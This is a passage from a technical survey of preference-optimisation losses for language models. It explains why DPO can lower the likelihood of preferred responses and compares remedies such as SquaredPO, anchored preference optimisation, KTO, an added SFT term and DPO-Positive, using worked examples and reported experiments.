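SFT on the preferred responses probably makes it more likely that DPO will lower their probability, but DPO can also lower it without this step. In the Reddit summary runs of Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, the implicit rewards of both responses fell when SFT came first. Without SFT, the average implicit reward showed no clear trend and the reward of the preferred summaries stayed above zero, as the argument predicts. But preferred tokens also lost probability without SFT in the one-token experiment, and Pipano and colleagues saw preferred Reddit summaries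 become less likely when they ran DPO directly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, without first fine-tuning it on those summaries.

Even where the argument's premises hold, it explains little about the size of the drop. A fall of 61 in log-probability, as in the GPT-2 run, would correspond to a KL divergence of 61, but that leaves unexplained why the policy moved so far from the reference meant to restrain it.

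### Many policies reach the lowest loss

Part of the explanation is that the DPO loss can reach its minimum very far from the reference. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model can adjust each response's probability separately. They prove that the loss is then minimised whenever every dispreferred response has zero probability and every preferred one has more than zero. The preferred responses' probabilities can be arbitrarily small, so a policy can minimise the loss while putting nearly all its probability on text that appears nowhere in the data.

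Suppose the reference policy assigns a probability of 0.1 to each response in a pair, and β = 0.1. If training raises the probability of the preferred response to 0.9 and lowers that of the dispreferred one to $9\times10^{-21}$, the loss is 0.01. The loss is the same if the preferred response falls to $10^{-10}$ and the dispreferred one to $10^{-30}$, although the model would then produce the preferred response once in ten billion attempts.

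A larger β does not rule out the second kind of policy. Fisch and colleagues conclude that β can limit how fast training approaches a degenerate solution but cannot change where it ends. Softer labels, which set finite odds as the target instead of certainty, cap the margin, but Asadi and colleagues show that they leave the two levels as unconstrained as before.

These results describe which policies the loss permits, but not which one training produces. To study that, Fisch and colleagues analysed a bag-of-words model, which gives each word one score regardless of its position. In a simple example, the vocabulary is "good", "bad" and "film", all equally likely at first, and the model is trained to prefer "good film" to "bad film" with β = 1. Each training step raises the score of "good", lowers the score of "bad" by the same amount, and leaves the score of "film" unchanged because both responses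 contain it.

| Change in the two scores | "good film" | "bad film" | "good good" | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.693 |
| ±1 | 0.163 | 0.022 | 0.443 | 0.127 |
| ±2 | 0.102 | 0.002 | 0.751 | 0.018 |
| ±3 | 0.045 | 0.0001 | 0.903 | 0.002 |

The preferred response's probability rises at first, then drops below its starting value, and the model ends up repeating "good". Fisch and colleagues proved the general pattern, in which a ceiling on the preferred response's probability falls step by step and probability moves to responses that repeat the word whose count differs most between the pair. The more words the two responses share, the faster the preferred one declines. A developer who stops training early enough to protect similar pairs may therefore stop too early for dissimilar ones. The example exaggerates the damage, because a real language model can learn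 that "film" should follow "good" and a bag of words cannot. But it shows that the decline can happen from a uniform reference, without SFT and with only one training pair.

### A penalty that covers only the pair

In *C2-DPO*, Asadi, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed that the DPO loss can also be derived from a problem whose KL penalty limits divergence from the reference only on the responses in the data. Under the optimal policy for that problem, the preferred and rejected responses both tend to lose probability. Pipano and colleagues extended the result from the KL divergence to a larger family of penalties.

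The family consists of f-divergences. Choose a function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. The f-divergence between the policy and the reference on a prompt $x$ is

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f\big(\rho(y)\big),\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The ratio $\rho(y)$ is 1 when the probability of response $y$ has not changed, and $f$ determines the penalty for moving away from 1. When $f(t)=t\log t$, the sum is the KL divergence in the RLHF objective.

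Now replace the KL penalty in RLHF with $D_f$. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response in the pair to the other can't improve the objective, so the marginal value $r(x,y)-\beta f'(\rho(y))$ must be the same for both. Rearranging gives

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta f'\big(\rho(y_w)\big)-\beta f'\big(\rho(y_l)\big)$$

Substituting the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry model gives a DPO-like loss. For the KL divergence, $f'(t)=\log t+1$, and the ones cancel in the difference between the two responses' rewards, leaving the standard DPO loss.

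The derivation uses only the two responses in the pair. If we delete the penalty on every response outside the data, the equation and the loss stay the same. This is the first lemma of Pipano and colleagues. The lemma requires both responses to have positive probability at the optimum, which holds if the slope of $f$ goes to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero. Earlier work had also required $f$ to be convex, but they show this is unnecessary.

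Their second lemma describes the solutions of the problem with the reduced penalty. The penalty on a response depends on $t\log t$, where $t$ is the response's probability divided by its reference probability. This function is lowest at $t=1/e\approx0.37$, where it equals −0.37, so a response lowers the total penalty most when its probability has dropped to 37% of the reference value. If the penalty covers all responses, the negative terms never outweigh the positive ones, because the lost probability has to go to other responses, whose terms are positive. But when the penalty covers only the pair, probability can move to responses outside the pair without adding to the penalty.

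For the proof, suppose a policy gives a response in the data more than $1/e$ of its reference probability, and some response outside the data has at least as high a reward. Moving the excess probability to the outside response does not reduce the expected reward. It lowers the penalty on the response in the data and adds no penalty for the outside response, so the original policy was not optimal. Every optimal policy therefore gives each response in the data at most $1/e$ of its reference probability.

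The running example, with reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, shows how far the two problems can diverge. Let the dispreferred response have a reward of 0 and everything else, including the preferred response, a reward of 1, with β = 1:

| Policy | Preferred | Dispreferred | Everything else | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.693 |
| Optimum with the penalty on all responses | 0.107 | 0.039 | 0.854 | 0.313 |
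| Optimum with the penalty on the pair only | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.950 | 0.313 |

The DPO loss is the same at both optima. A stronger penalty would not bring the pair back to the reference, because the penalty is lowest when each probability is $1/e$ of its reference value. At β = 100, the pair-only optimum gives 0.037 and 0.036.

The preferred response can lose probability even at the right optimum, because it is only the better of two and better responses may exist. If every response outside the pair had a reward of 3, and so were better than the preferred one, the ordinary RLHF solution would also lower the preferred response's probability, to 0.017. The pair-only solution would lower it to 0.005.

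The assumption that some response outside the data is at least as good is plausible, because the data cover so few of the possible responses. The lemma's connection to training is weaker, because the lemma describes the solutions of one optimisation problem that leads to the DPO loss, and a model trained on that loss need not reach any of them. In the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues, preferred responses became more likely when each pair contained a refusal and a compliant answer, which could not happen if the lemma's bound held for every DPO run.

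### Divergences that do not force a fall

The same proof works for any $f$ with a single minimum, at a point $c$ between 0 and 1, if $c$ replaces $1/e$. For any such $f$, every solution of the pair-only problem makes both responses less likely. To avoid this, $f$ must have its minimum at 1 or above. Pipano and colleagues call such functions displacement-resistant.

| Method | $f(t)$ | Lowest point | Cap on both responses |
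|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $t\log t$ | 0.37 | 37% of reference |
| χPO | $\tfrac12(t-1)^2+t\log t$ | 0.57 | 57% of reference |
| SquaredPO | $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$ | 1 | 100% of reference |

χPO is a 2025 variant of DPO designed to prevent over-optimisation. Its squared term alone has its minimum at 1, but the slope at zero is only −1, so that term can't produce a DPO-like loss by itself. SquaredPO, the new method, meets both requirements with a function that is not convex. Its cap of 100% means that the pair-only solutions no longer have to lower the preferred response, but they still can't raise it.

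The derivative of SquaredPO's function is $(\log t)/t$, which gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SquaredPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\log\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_w)}-\beta\,\frac{\log\rho(y_l)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)$$

This is DPO with a separate β for each response, equal to the original β divided by $\rho$. When a response's probability halves, its β doubles. Pipano and colleagues expect this to counteract displacement, because a preferred response is regularised more strongly as it loses probability.

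However, the SquaredPO loss does not penalise displacement as such. Policies A, B and C all had a DPO loss of 0.223, but with β = 1 their SquaredPO losses are 0.163, about $10^{-9}$ and 0.610, so the displaced policy B has by far the lowest. Once the dispreferred response has become unlikely, dividing by $\rho$ greatly magnifies its term, and this outweighs the change in the preferred response's term.

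SquaredPO limits the drift, probably because its gradient fades after a much smaller change in log-probability than DPO's does. Suppose the preferred response's log-probability stays fixed and β = 0.01. To bring the loss down to 0.01, DPO has to lower the dispreferred response's log-probability by about 460, while SquaredPO has to lower it by only 4.6. The factor $1/\rho$ grows so quickly that Pipano and colleagues had to cap it at $e^{50}$ to avoid numerical overflow.

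### SquaredPO against DPO

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Reddit summaries for four epochs with each loss, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. SquaredPO still made preferred summaries less likely, but by less than DPO did, and the most extreme drops disappeared.

Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. With Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, the shares were 35.6% under DPO and 1.6% under SquaredPO. The near-universal decline under DPO therefore depends on the model or the data, but SquaredPO reduced the decline in both cases.

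For quality, GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 512 held-out posts with those of the original model:

| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

With further training, DPO deteriorated badly, χPO deteriorated slightly, and SquaredPO did not deteriorate. This order matches the order of their functions' lowest points. After one epoch, however, DPO had the highest win rate in the table, though its lead was within the margin of error. DPO and SquaredPO also had almost the same scores on general benchmarks after one epoch. DPO scored 29.6% and SquaredPO 29.2% on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, and they scored 7.925 and 7.924 out of 10, respectively, on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions.

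The experiment is better evidence that SquaredPO protects against training too long than that it produces a better model. Its win rates stayed within about a point of 50%, which a model that had hardly changed would also score. All three methods used β = 0.01, a standard choice for DPO that Pipano and colleagues did not tune for SquaredPO. This β restrains DPO far less than SquaredPO, as the calculation with 460 and 4.6 shows, and the comparison includes no DPO run with a larger β. Some of SquaredPO's stability may therefore come from a stronger effective penalty rather than from the position of its minimum.

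Pipano and colleagues say their condition is necessary for avoiding displacement, but that they have not shown it to be sufficient. The second lemma shows it is necessary only for optimal solutions of the pair-only problem, and the condition does not account for how training changes the model. At the first step both ratios are 1, and SquaredPO pushes the preferred response up and the dispreferred one down with equal force, as DPO does, so gradient entanglement can lower the preferred response's probability under either loss.

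## Anchored preference optimisation and how it changes training

A preference pair records which of two responses a rater liked better, but not whether either is better than what the model already writes. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, argued that developers need to consider this when they choose a loss. Suppose the preferred responses in a dataset are about 8 out of 10 in quality, the dispreferred ones 6, and the model's own answers usually 9. Making the preferred responses more likely may then make the model worse, even if every label is correct. The same training should help a model whose answers are usually a 5.

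The first case arises easily. About 80% of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback came from models that rank below Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between models' answers. A weaker model can still write the better answer to a particular prompt, so probably fewer than 80% of the preferred responses are worse than Llama's own. But a developer who trains Llama-3-8B-Instruct on this dataset can't assume that the preferred responses are worth imitating.

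Developers cannot express the difference in DPO, because its loss depends only on the margin. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues add an anchor, a fixed level relative to which the loss pushes an individual response's likelihood up or down. Their anchor is an implicit reward of zero, where the response is as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy. They define anchored preference optimisation (APO) broadly, as any loss that favours the preferred response and also constrains at least one of the two rewards separately. They focus mostly on two such losses.

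### The two losses

Write $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the preferred and dispreferred responses. The losses for one pair are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}}=\sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

The APO-zero loss falls when the preferred response becomes more likely and when the dispreferred one becomes less likely. The APO-down loss has two terms. The first falls as the preferred response becomes less likely, and the second falls as the margin between the preferred and dispreferred responses grows. To lower both terms, training has to make both responses less likely, with a larger decrease for the dispreferred one.

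The three example policies, which DPO rates equally, show the difference:

| Policy | Preferred | Dispreferred | DPO loss | APO-zero loss | APO-down loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.223 | −0.333 | −0.133 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.223 | −0.195 | −0.514 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.223 | −0.282 | 0.028 |

Policy A, where the two probabilities move in opposite directions, has the lowest APO-zero loss of all the policies that make the preferred response four times as likely as the dispreferred one. For any margin $m$, the APO-zero loss is lowest when $r_w=m/2$ and $r_l=-m/2$, whereas the DPO loss is the same for every policy with that margin.

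APO-down ranks the displaced policy B first and rates C slightly worse than no training. It also resolves the tie, but when the margin is fixed, the second term is constant and the first keeps falling as both responses become less likely. The anchor therefore pushes the preferred response's likelihood down without setting a level where it should end up.

APO-zero does not rule out displacement either. Policy B has a lower APO-zero loss than the reference, so a model can reduce this loss while its preferred responses become less likely. But if the preferred response has lost probability, $\sigma(r_w)$ is below 0.5 and the loss stays above −0.5, halfway to its minimum of −1. The DPO loss can get arbitrarily close to its minimum even when the preferred response has lost probability.

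APO-zero is also a sum of two separate terms, one for each response. If a developer swapped dispreferred responses between pairs, while still computing each one's reward from its own prompt, the average loss over the dataset would not change. The loss treats preferred responses as good and dispreferred ones as bad, without comparing the two within a pair. Preference labels only rank the two responses, so the developer adds this stronger judgement by choosing APO-zero, and would add a different one by choosing APO-down.

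### How hard each loss pushes

The incentive weights, which measure the upward push on the preferred response and the downward push on the dispreferred one, follow from differentiating the losses. Let $\delta(t)=\sigma(t)(1-\sigma(t))$, the slope of the sigmoid. It peaks at 0.25 when $t=0$ and shrinks towards zero on both sides. For APO-zero, the weights are

$$d_w=\beta\,\delta(r_w),\qquad d_l=\beta\,\delta(r_l)$$

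and for APO-down they are

$$d_w=\beta\big[\delta(r_w-r_l)-\delta(r_w)\big],\qquad d_l=\beta\,\delta(r_w-r_l)$$

A negative $d_w$ means that the loss pushes the preferred response down. The table gives $d_w$ and then $d_l$, both divided by $\beta$, at four points that a training run might pass through:

| $r_w$ and $r_l$ | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.250, 0.250 | 0, 0.250 |
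| −0.2 and −1.2 | 0.269, 0.269 | 0.248, 0.178 | −0.051, 0.197 |
| 2 and −2 | 0.018, 0.018 | 0.105, 0.105 | −0.087, 0.018 |
| −4 and −8 | 0.018, 0.018 | 0.018, 0.0003 | 0, 0.018 |

At the first step, APO-zero, like DPO, gives equal weight to raising the likelihood of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one. Its update is half the size of DPO's but points in the same direction, so if shared parameters make both likelihoods fall under DPO, they also make both fall under APO-zero.

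The difference appears once the rewards have moved. In the earlier gradient example, with $\|g_w\|^2=4$, $\|g_l\|^2=9$ and $g_w\cdot g_l=5$, the preferred response becomes more likely and the dispreferred one less likely if the ratio $d_w/d_l$ lies in the disentanglement band, from 1.25 to 1.8. Equal weights make both responses less likely, and the log-probability of the dispreferred one falls four times as fast. Its reward therefore moves away from the anchor faster, and its weight $d_l$ shrinks sooner. When the rewards are −0.2 and −1.2, the ratio is 1.39, inside the band, so the next step makes the preferred response more likely.

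If the gradients never changed in this example, the preferred response's reward under APO-zero would fall to just above −0.2, when the dispreferred response's reward was near −1. With $\beta=0.1$, the preferred response would be about six times less likely at that low point than at the start, and the dispreferred one about 18,000 times less likely. The preferred response's reward would then rise, and would be positive again by the time the dispreferred response's reward reached about −1.4. Under DPO, the preferred response's reward would continue to fall.

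From the first step, APO-down behaves differently, because it starts with no direct push on the preferred response. The only push is downward on the dispreferred response, and it affects the preferred response through the shared parameters. In the gradient example, the preferred response falls by 5 units for every 9 that the dispreferred one falls. If the two gradients were unrelated, the preferred response would not move at first, and would begin to fall only after the dispreferred one had, because $d_w$ is then negative. When the preferred reward is 0 and the dispreferred reward is −1, the downward push on the preferred response is about a quarter as strong as the push on the dispreferred one.

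For any negative $r_l$, the direct push on the preferred response is zero when its reward is $r_l/2$, downward when its reward is higher, and upward when it is lower. For example, when the preferred reward is −1 and the dispreferred reward is −1.2, $d_w$ is $+0.051\beta$. APO-down therefore counteracts the fall when shared parameters have pulled the preferred response down too far, although the halfway point also falls with the dispreferred reward.

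### How much control the anchor gives

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe APO as offering "fine-grained control over each of the rewards". The formulas support a weaker claim, because the loss sets only the weight on each response's gradient, and the change in a response's probability also depends on the gradients themselves.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the two gradients point in exactly the same direction and the dispreferred response's gradient is 1.5 times as long. Any update then moves both log-probabilities the same way, with the dispreferred one moving 1.5 times as far. Under APO-zero, both fall until the ratio of the weights reaches 1.5, at rewards of about −1.25 for the preferred response and −1.87 for the dispreferred one. The loss has then gone from 0 to −0.09. At $\beta=0.1$, the preferred response has become more than 250,000 times less likely, and it never recovers,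 because no choice of weights can raise its log-probability while lowering the other's. Real gradients are never perfectly aligned, but those of two similar refusals may be close enough to make recovery slow.

Saturation also limits this control. Once a preferred response's reward has dropped to −4, APO-zero pushes it up only 7% as strongly as at the start of training, so the correction is weakest for the most displaced responses. Implicit rewards sum over tokens, so a long response can reach such a low reward after a small drop in each token's log-probability. At $\beta=0.1$, a 500-token response has a reward of −4 when its log-probability has fallen by an average of 0.08 per token.

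*mDPO* (2024) used the name "anchored preference optimization" two months before D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, but for a different loss, in a method for models that process images and text. It adds to DPO the term $-\log\sigma(r_w-c)$, where $c$ is a chosen anchor value. With $c=0$, the extra push on the preferred response is $0.5\beta$ at a reward of zero and $0.98\beta$ at −4, so it grows as the reward falls. The term can only push the preferred response's probability up, which is wrong for a model that already writes better answers than the preferred ones.

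D'Oosterlinck and colleagues justify saturation with a theory from the work on KTO, a related method, that training is more robust if a response's effect on the updates shrinks once its likelihood has changed a lot. Saturation keeps a few hard-to-learn pairs from dominating the updates, but it also leaves some displaced responses at their lowered likelihood.

*Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (Yao, Yuan and Chen, 2025) makes the opposite criticism, that APO-zero's gradient shrinks too slowly on pairs the model already ranks well. The gradient weights support this. At rewards of 2 and −2, APO-zero's weight is still 42% of its initial value, compared with under 4% for DPO. The paper replaces each sigmoid with a hinge, whose gradient stays constant until the reward passes a margin and then drops to zero.

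Their experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct did not really test this idea. They report that the log-ratios rarely passed the margin even late in training, so the hinge seldom switched off. While the hinge is active, it pushes both responses equally hard, as DPO does, and lacks APO-zero's correction. The hinge version scored two points higher than APO-zero on AlpacaEval, but the standard deviation was about 1.7, so we can't conclude much from its lead.

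### Evidence on where the likelihoods go

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked the rewards of 100 held-out pairs from each of four datasets while training Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On every dataset, APO-zero gave the highest rewards for both responses and APO-down gave the lowest. DPO's rewards followed those of APO-zero in the first steps, then fell and followed those of APO-down for the rest of training. The early agreement is expected from the weights, which start DPO and APO-zero in the same direction. The later decline under DPO fits the gradient example, where a ratio fixed at 1 keeps lowering both responses.

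The curves show that a developer can raise or lower the likelihoods by choosing a loss. Ranking the three losses by reward gives weaker evidence of this, because APO-zero's rewards could be the highest and still be negative for some preferred responses.

A study of speech synthesis tested the direction itself. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, trained CosyVoice, a 300-million-parameter model that writes speech as a sequence of tokens. The preferred responses were real recordings and the dispreferred ones were the model's own output. They then measured how the log-likelihood of a fixed set of recordings had changed:

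| Loss | β | Mean change per token | Share of recordings that became more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | −0.348 | 0% |
| APO-zero | 0.1 | +0.083 | 99.8% |
| DPO | 0.01 | −3.473 | 0% |
| APO-zero | 0.01 | +0.056 | 97.7% |

The pattern held in their other experiments, which added a second model, a second source of preferred speech and a two-stage training schedule. The average log-likelihood of the preferred speech rose in all nine of their APO-zero runs, but in only one of nine with DPO. This is the best available evidence that APO-zero usually makes the preferred response more likely. However, the pairs contrast recorded or expert speech with the model's own, and those responses may have less in common than two refusals do. It is therefore still unclear how APO-zero would do on the hardest text pairs.

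APO-zero controlled the size of the changes less well. In the same experiment, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 increased the average fall of the model's original outputs from 0.5 to 9.2 per token. How much the push fades depends on the reward, so when $\beta$ is ten times smaller, a response has to move ten times as far before the push fades by the same amount.

### Choosing between the variants

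D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose using APO-zero when the preferred responses are generally better than what the model writes, and APO-down when they are generally worse. In their experiments, APO-zero did best on pairs where GPT-4 Turbo had improved the model's answers, and APO-down did best on pairs written mostly by weaker models.

APO-down deliberately causes likelihood displacement. It lowers the probability of both responses in a pair without specifying which outputs gain that probability. The squeezing effect suggests that much of it goes to outputs that were already likely under the model, which should be good if the model is better than its data. APO-down therefore relies on the displacement being benign. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recorded curves only for the two responses in each pair, so the curves don't show whether the displacement was benign for a particular prompt.

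APO-down could fail on refusals. Suppose a model refuses an unsafe request nine times out of ten and complies otherwise, and a pair contains two of the refusals. APO-down would lower the probability of both, and some of that probability could move to compliant answers. By the rule, APO-zero suits this pair better, since the winner of two samples from the model is on average slightly better than the model's usual output. But APO-zero's correction works slowly on pairs like two similar refusals.

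The rule also requires knowing how good the model is relative to its data. Leaderboard ranks give only an average over many prompts, and the comparison may change during training. A preferred response that was better than the model's own at the start can be worse by the end while the loss continues to raise its likelihood, a problem that saturation reduces but does not eliminate.

Most real datasets contain both kinds of pair. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the variant separately for each pair, using an existing reward model to score the pairs before training, but they did not test this. The rule compares the preferred response with what the model would write, so a developer would also have to sample and score the model's own answer to each prompt. Reward models make errors, and an error here would push a response's probability in the wrong direction, which is worse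 than giving a pair too much or too little weight.

### KTO and a moving anchor

The same framework covers KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced earlier in 2024. KTO trains on single responses, each labelled desirable or undesirable, so it does not need preference pairs. The loss pushes the rewards of desirable responses above an anchor and those of undesirable ones below it. The anchor is based on the KL divergence between the current policy and the reference, so it starts at zero and rises as the policy moves away from the reference.

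D'Oosterlinck and colleagues wrote down a version for pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO-pair}}=-\sigma(r_w-\beta\,\mathrm{KL})-\sigma(\beta\,\mathrm{KL}-r_l)$$

Since $\sigma(-t)=1-\sigma(t)$, this equals APO-zero with $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ subtracted from both rewards, minus a constant of 1. The two losses have the same gradient at the start of training and differ as the policy changes. KL is never negative, so KTO always pushes the preferred response towards a positive reward. The dispreferred response only has to fall below the anchor, so it can become more likely than it was under the reference.

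The moving anchor can strengthen the correction for displacement. If $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ is treated as fixed during each step and has reached 0.5, responses with rewards of −0.2 and −1.2 are 0.7 and 1.7 below the anchor. The ratio of their weights is then 1.70, compared with 1.39 under APO-zero. If the anchor rises to 1, the ratio becomes 1.98, which is above the band in the gradient example, and both responses become more likely.

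The original work on KTO, as D'Oosterlinck and colleagues discuss, found that KTO worked well without a prior round of SFT on the preferred responses, whereas DPO benefited from one. The reason may be that KTO already pushes preferred responses above their reference likelihood, which is part of what SFT would do. But if the model is better than its data, this push teaches it to imitate worse answers, and KTO has no setting that corresponds to APO-down.

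*Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) raises another objection to any single constant anchor. Reward levels can differ between prompts, so a constant that separates good responses from bad ones on one prompt may put the preferred response on the wrong side on another. The paper proposes an anchor that accounts for uncertainty, although it also used a constant of zero when training on several datasets together.

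### Released models that used APO

At least two openly released language models went through a stage of APO. Hugging Face used it to train SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer directly or reason at length first. For the reasoning mode, the preferred responses came from Qwen3-32B and the dispreferred ones from Qwen3-0.6B, according to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025). The preference pairs for the direct mode came from an existing dataset, Tulu 3.

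The choice of APO-zero fits the rule, since answers from a model ten times larger are likely to be better than SmolLM3's own, but Hugging Face chose it by experiment. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes the company's comparison of several losses, which developers can swap by changing one line when using its training library. APO-zero improved on the SFT model by 15 to 20 points on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and had the best overall results on tasks outside the training data.

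Hugging Face also tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.99 and found that 0.1 worked best. Lower values produced a model worse than the one before preference training. In these losses, a lower $\beta$ permits more drift from the reference, so the result is evidence that too much drift does harm. The playbook reverses this effect, describing a low $\beta$ as keeping the model close to the reference, and concludes that fitting the preferences matters more than staying close.

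Hugging Face made the released model by averaging several APO checkpoints and mixing the result with an earlier checkpoint, at weights of 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. It did this because the model had become worse at handling long texts, a problem it traced mainly to an earlier stage of training.

The second model is EngGPT2-16B-A3B, from the Italian company Engineering Group, which has 16 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them at a time. In *EngGPT2*, Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) followed the SmolLM3 recipe for making pairs, with the same two Qwen3 models, and trained for one epoch on about a billion tokens. They say the loss is based on APO but don't name the variant. They too averaged checkpoints afterwards, and chose a mix that gave most of the weight to the SFT model.

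Between the SFT and APO stages, the model's score rose from 50.7 to 57.3 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 53 to 70 on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition. The AIME gain is about five more problems out of 30. Ciarfaglia and colleagues report no run with DPO on the same pairs, so it is unknown how much the anchor contributed to these gains. Training on answers from a much stronger model could account for most of them.

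## Other ways to keep the preferred response likely

Anchored preference optimisation replaces DPO's loss, while most other remedies modify it. The first of these, from 2024, add a term that depends on the preferred response's own likelihood. A second group, which began in 2025, reduces how strongly the loss lowers the dispreferred response's likelihood, and its 2026 versions adjust that strength during training.

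### An added likelihood term

The simplest remedy is to add an SFT term for the preferred response. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term. The computing cost is close to zero, because DPO already needs the preferred response's log-probability.

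The SFT term adds a constant $\alpha/|y_w|$ to the upward incentive weight. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, $\alpha=1$ and the preferred response has 200 tokens. The term then adds 0.005 to DPO's initial push of 0.05 in each direction, so the upward weight starts at only 1.1 times the downward weight. This ratio rises as the margin grows, because DPO's push shrinks while the SFT term's stays constant. In the earlier gradient example, where the disentanglement band runs from 1.25 to 1.8, both responses would fall until the margin reached about 1.4, then move apart until it reached 2.7, and after that both would rise. The SFT term does not depend on the reference policy, so it adds the same weight whether the preferred response has doubled or halved in probability.

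Pang and colleagues started from Llama-2-70B-Chat and sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. They paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that didn't, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. After one round, accuracy on the test problems was:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on the correct solutions only | 65.2% |
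| DPO with the SFT term | 73.1% |

The log-probability of the correct solutions fell under plain DPO and rose when the SFT term was added. SFT alone also raised the log-probability of the wrong solutions, almost to the level of the correct ones, which suggests that pushing the wrong solutions down was useful too. Running SFT first and plain DPO afterwards gave an accuracy of only 60.3%, so the SFT term has to act during preference training. Three more rounds, each with fresh pairs from the latest model, raised accuracy to 81.6%.

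*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta added the term with a coefficient of 0.2 to stop the log-probability of preferred responses from falling, and also left formatting tokens out of the DPO loss. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes using the term with $\alpha=1$ to train an 8-billion-parameter model that grades other models' answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that TRL, Hugging Face's training library, has a built-in setting for combining the term with DPO.

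The case for the term is weaker outside mathematics. *AIPO* (2024) added it to a DPO-like loss for repeated rounds of training, but the model had already been improving without it, even as the log-probabilities of both responses fell. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop in refusals but helped less than removing pairs with similar responses.

### A penalty below the reference level

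DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only on preferred responses that have become less likely than they were under the reference policy. In terms of the implicit rewards $r_w$ and $r_l$, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r_w-r_l-\lambda\max(0,\,-r_w)\big)$$

If $r_w$ is zero or higher, the last term is zero and the loss equals DPO's. If $r_w$ is negative, the penalty reduces the margin by $\lambda$ times the amount by which $r_w$ falls below zero. With $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=1$, the loss of the displaced policy B rises from 0.223 to 0.486, while the losses of A and C stay at 0.223. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) reports that Pal and colleagues used much larger weights, from 5 to 500.

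When the preferred response drops below its reference level, the ratio of the incentive weights jumps from 1 to $1+\lambda$. In the gradient example with $\lambda=5$, each step taken above the reference level lowers the preferred response by 1 unit and the dispreferred one by 4, while each step taken below it raises them by 19 and 21 units respectively. The preferred response therefore hovers around its reference level, with roughly one step in twenty offsetting the decrease from the other nineteen. The dispreferred response still falls by an average of 2.75 units per step.

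Of these methods, this one comes closest to setting a lower limit on the preferred response's likelihood, but the likelihood can still fall below that limit. *Rethinking DPO* points out that the loss still reaches its minimum when the dispreferred response has zero probability and the preferred one has any probability above zero. For example, with $\beta=\lambda=1$, a policy that makes the preferred response 20 times less likely and the dispreferred one 160,000 times less likely has a loss of 0.0025.

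*Rethinking DPO* also objects that the penalty becomes substantial only when the preferred response's probability is close to zero. That seems too harsh for the weights Pal and colleagues used, because with $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=50$, halving the preferred response's probability already reduces the margin by 3.5. But the penalty doesn't constrain responses outside the pair, and in *Rethinking DPO*'s experiments, DPO-Positive could still make such responses more likely, as DPO does.

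*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) introduces a newer, different method that is also abbreviated DPOP. It keeps the pairwise loss and adds a penalty on the answer that the reference policy produces when it always picks its most likely next token. Squeezing tends to move probability towards answers like that one, so the penalty applies to an answer that is likely to gain probability. If the model is better than its data, however, the penalised answer may be the best one available.

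### Thresholds and targets

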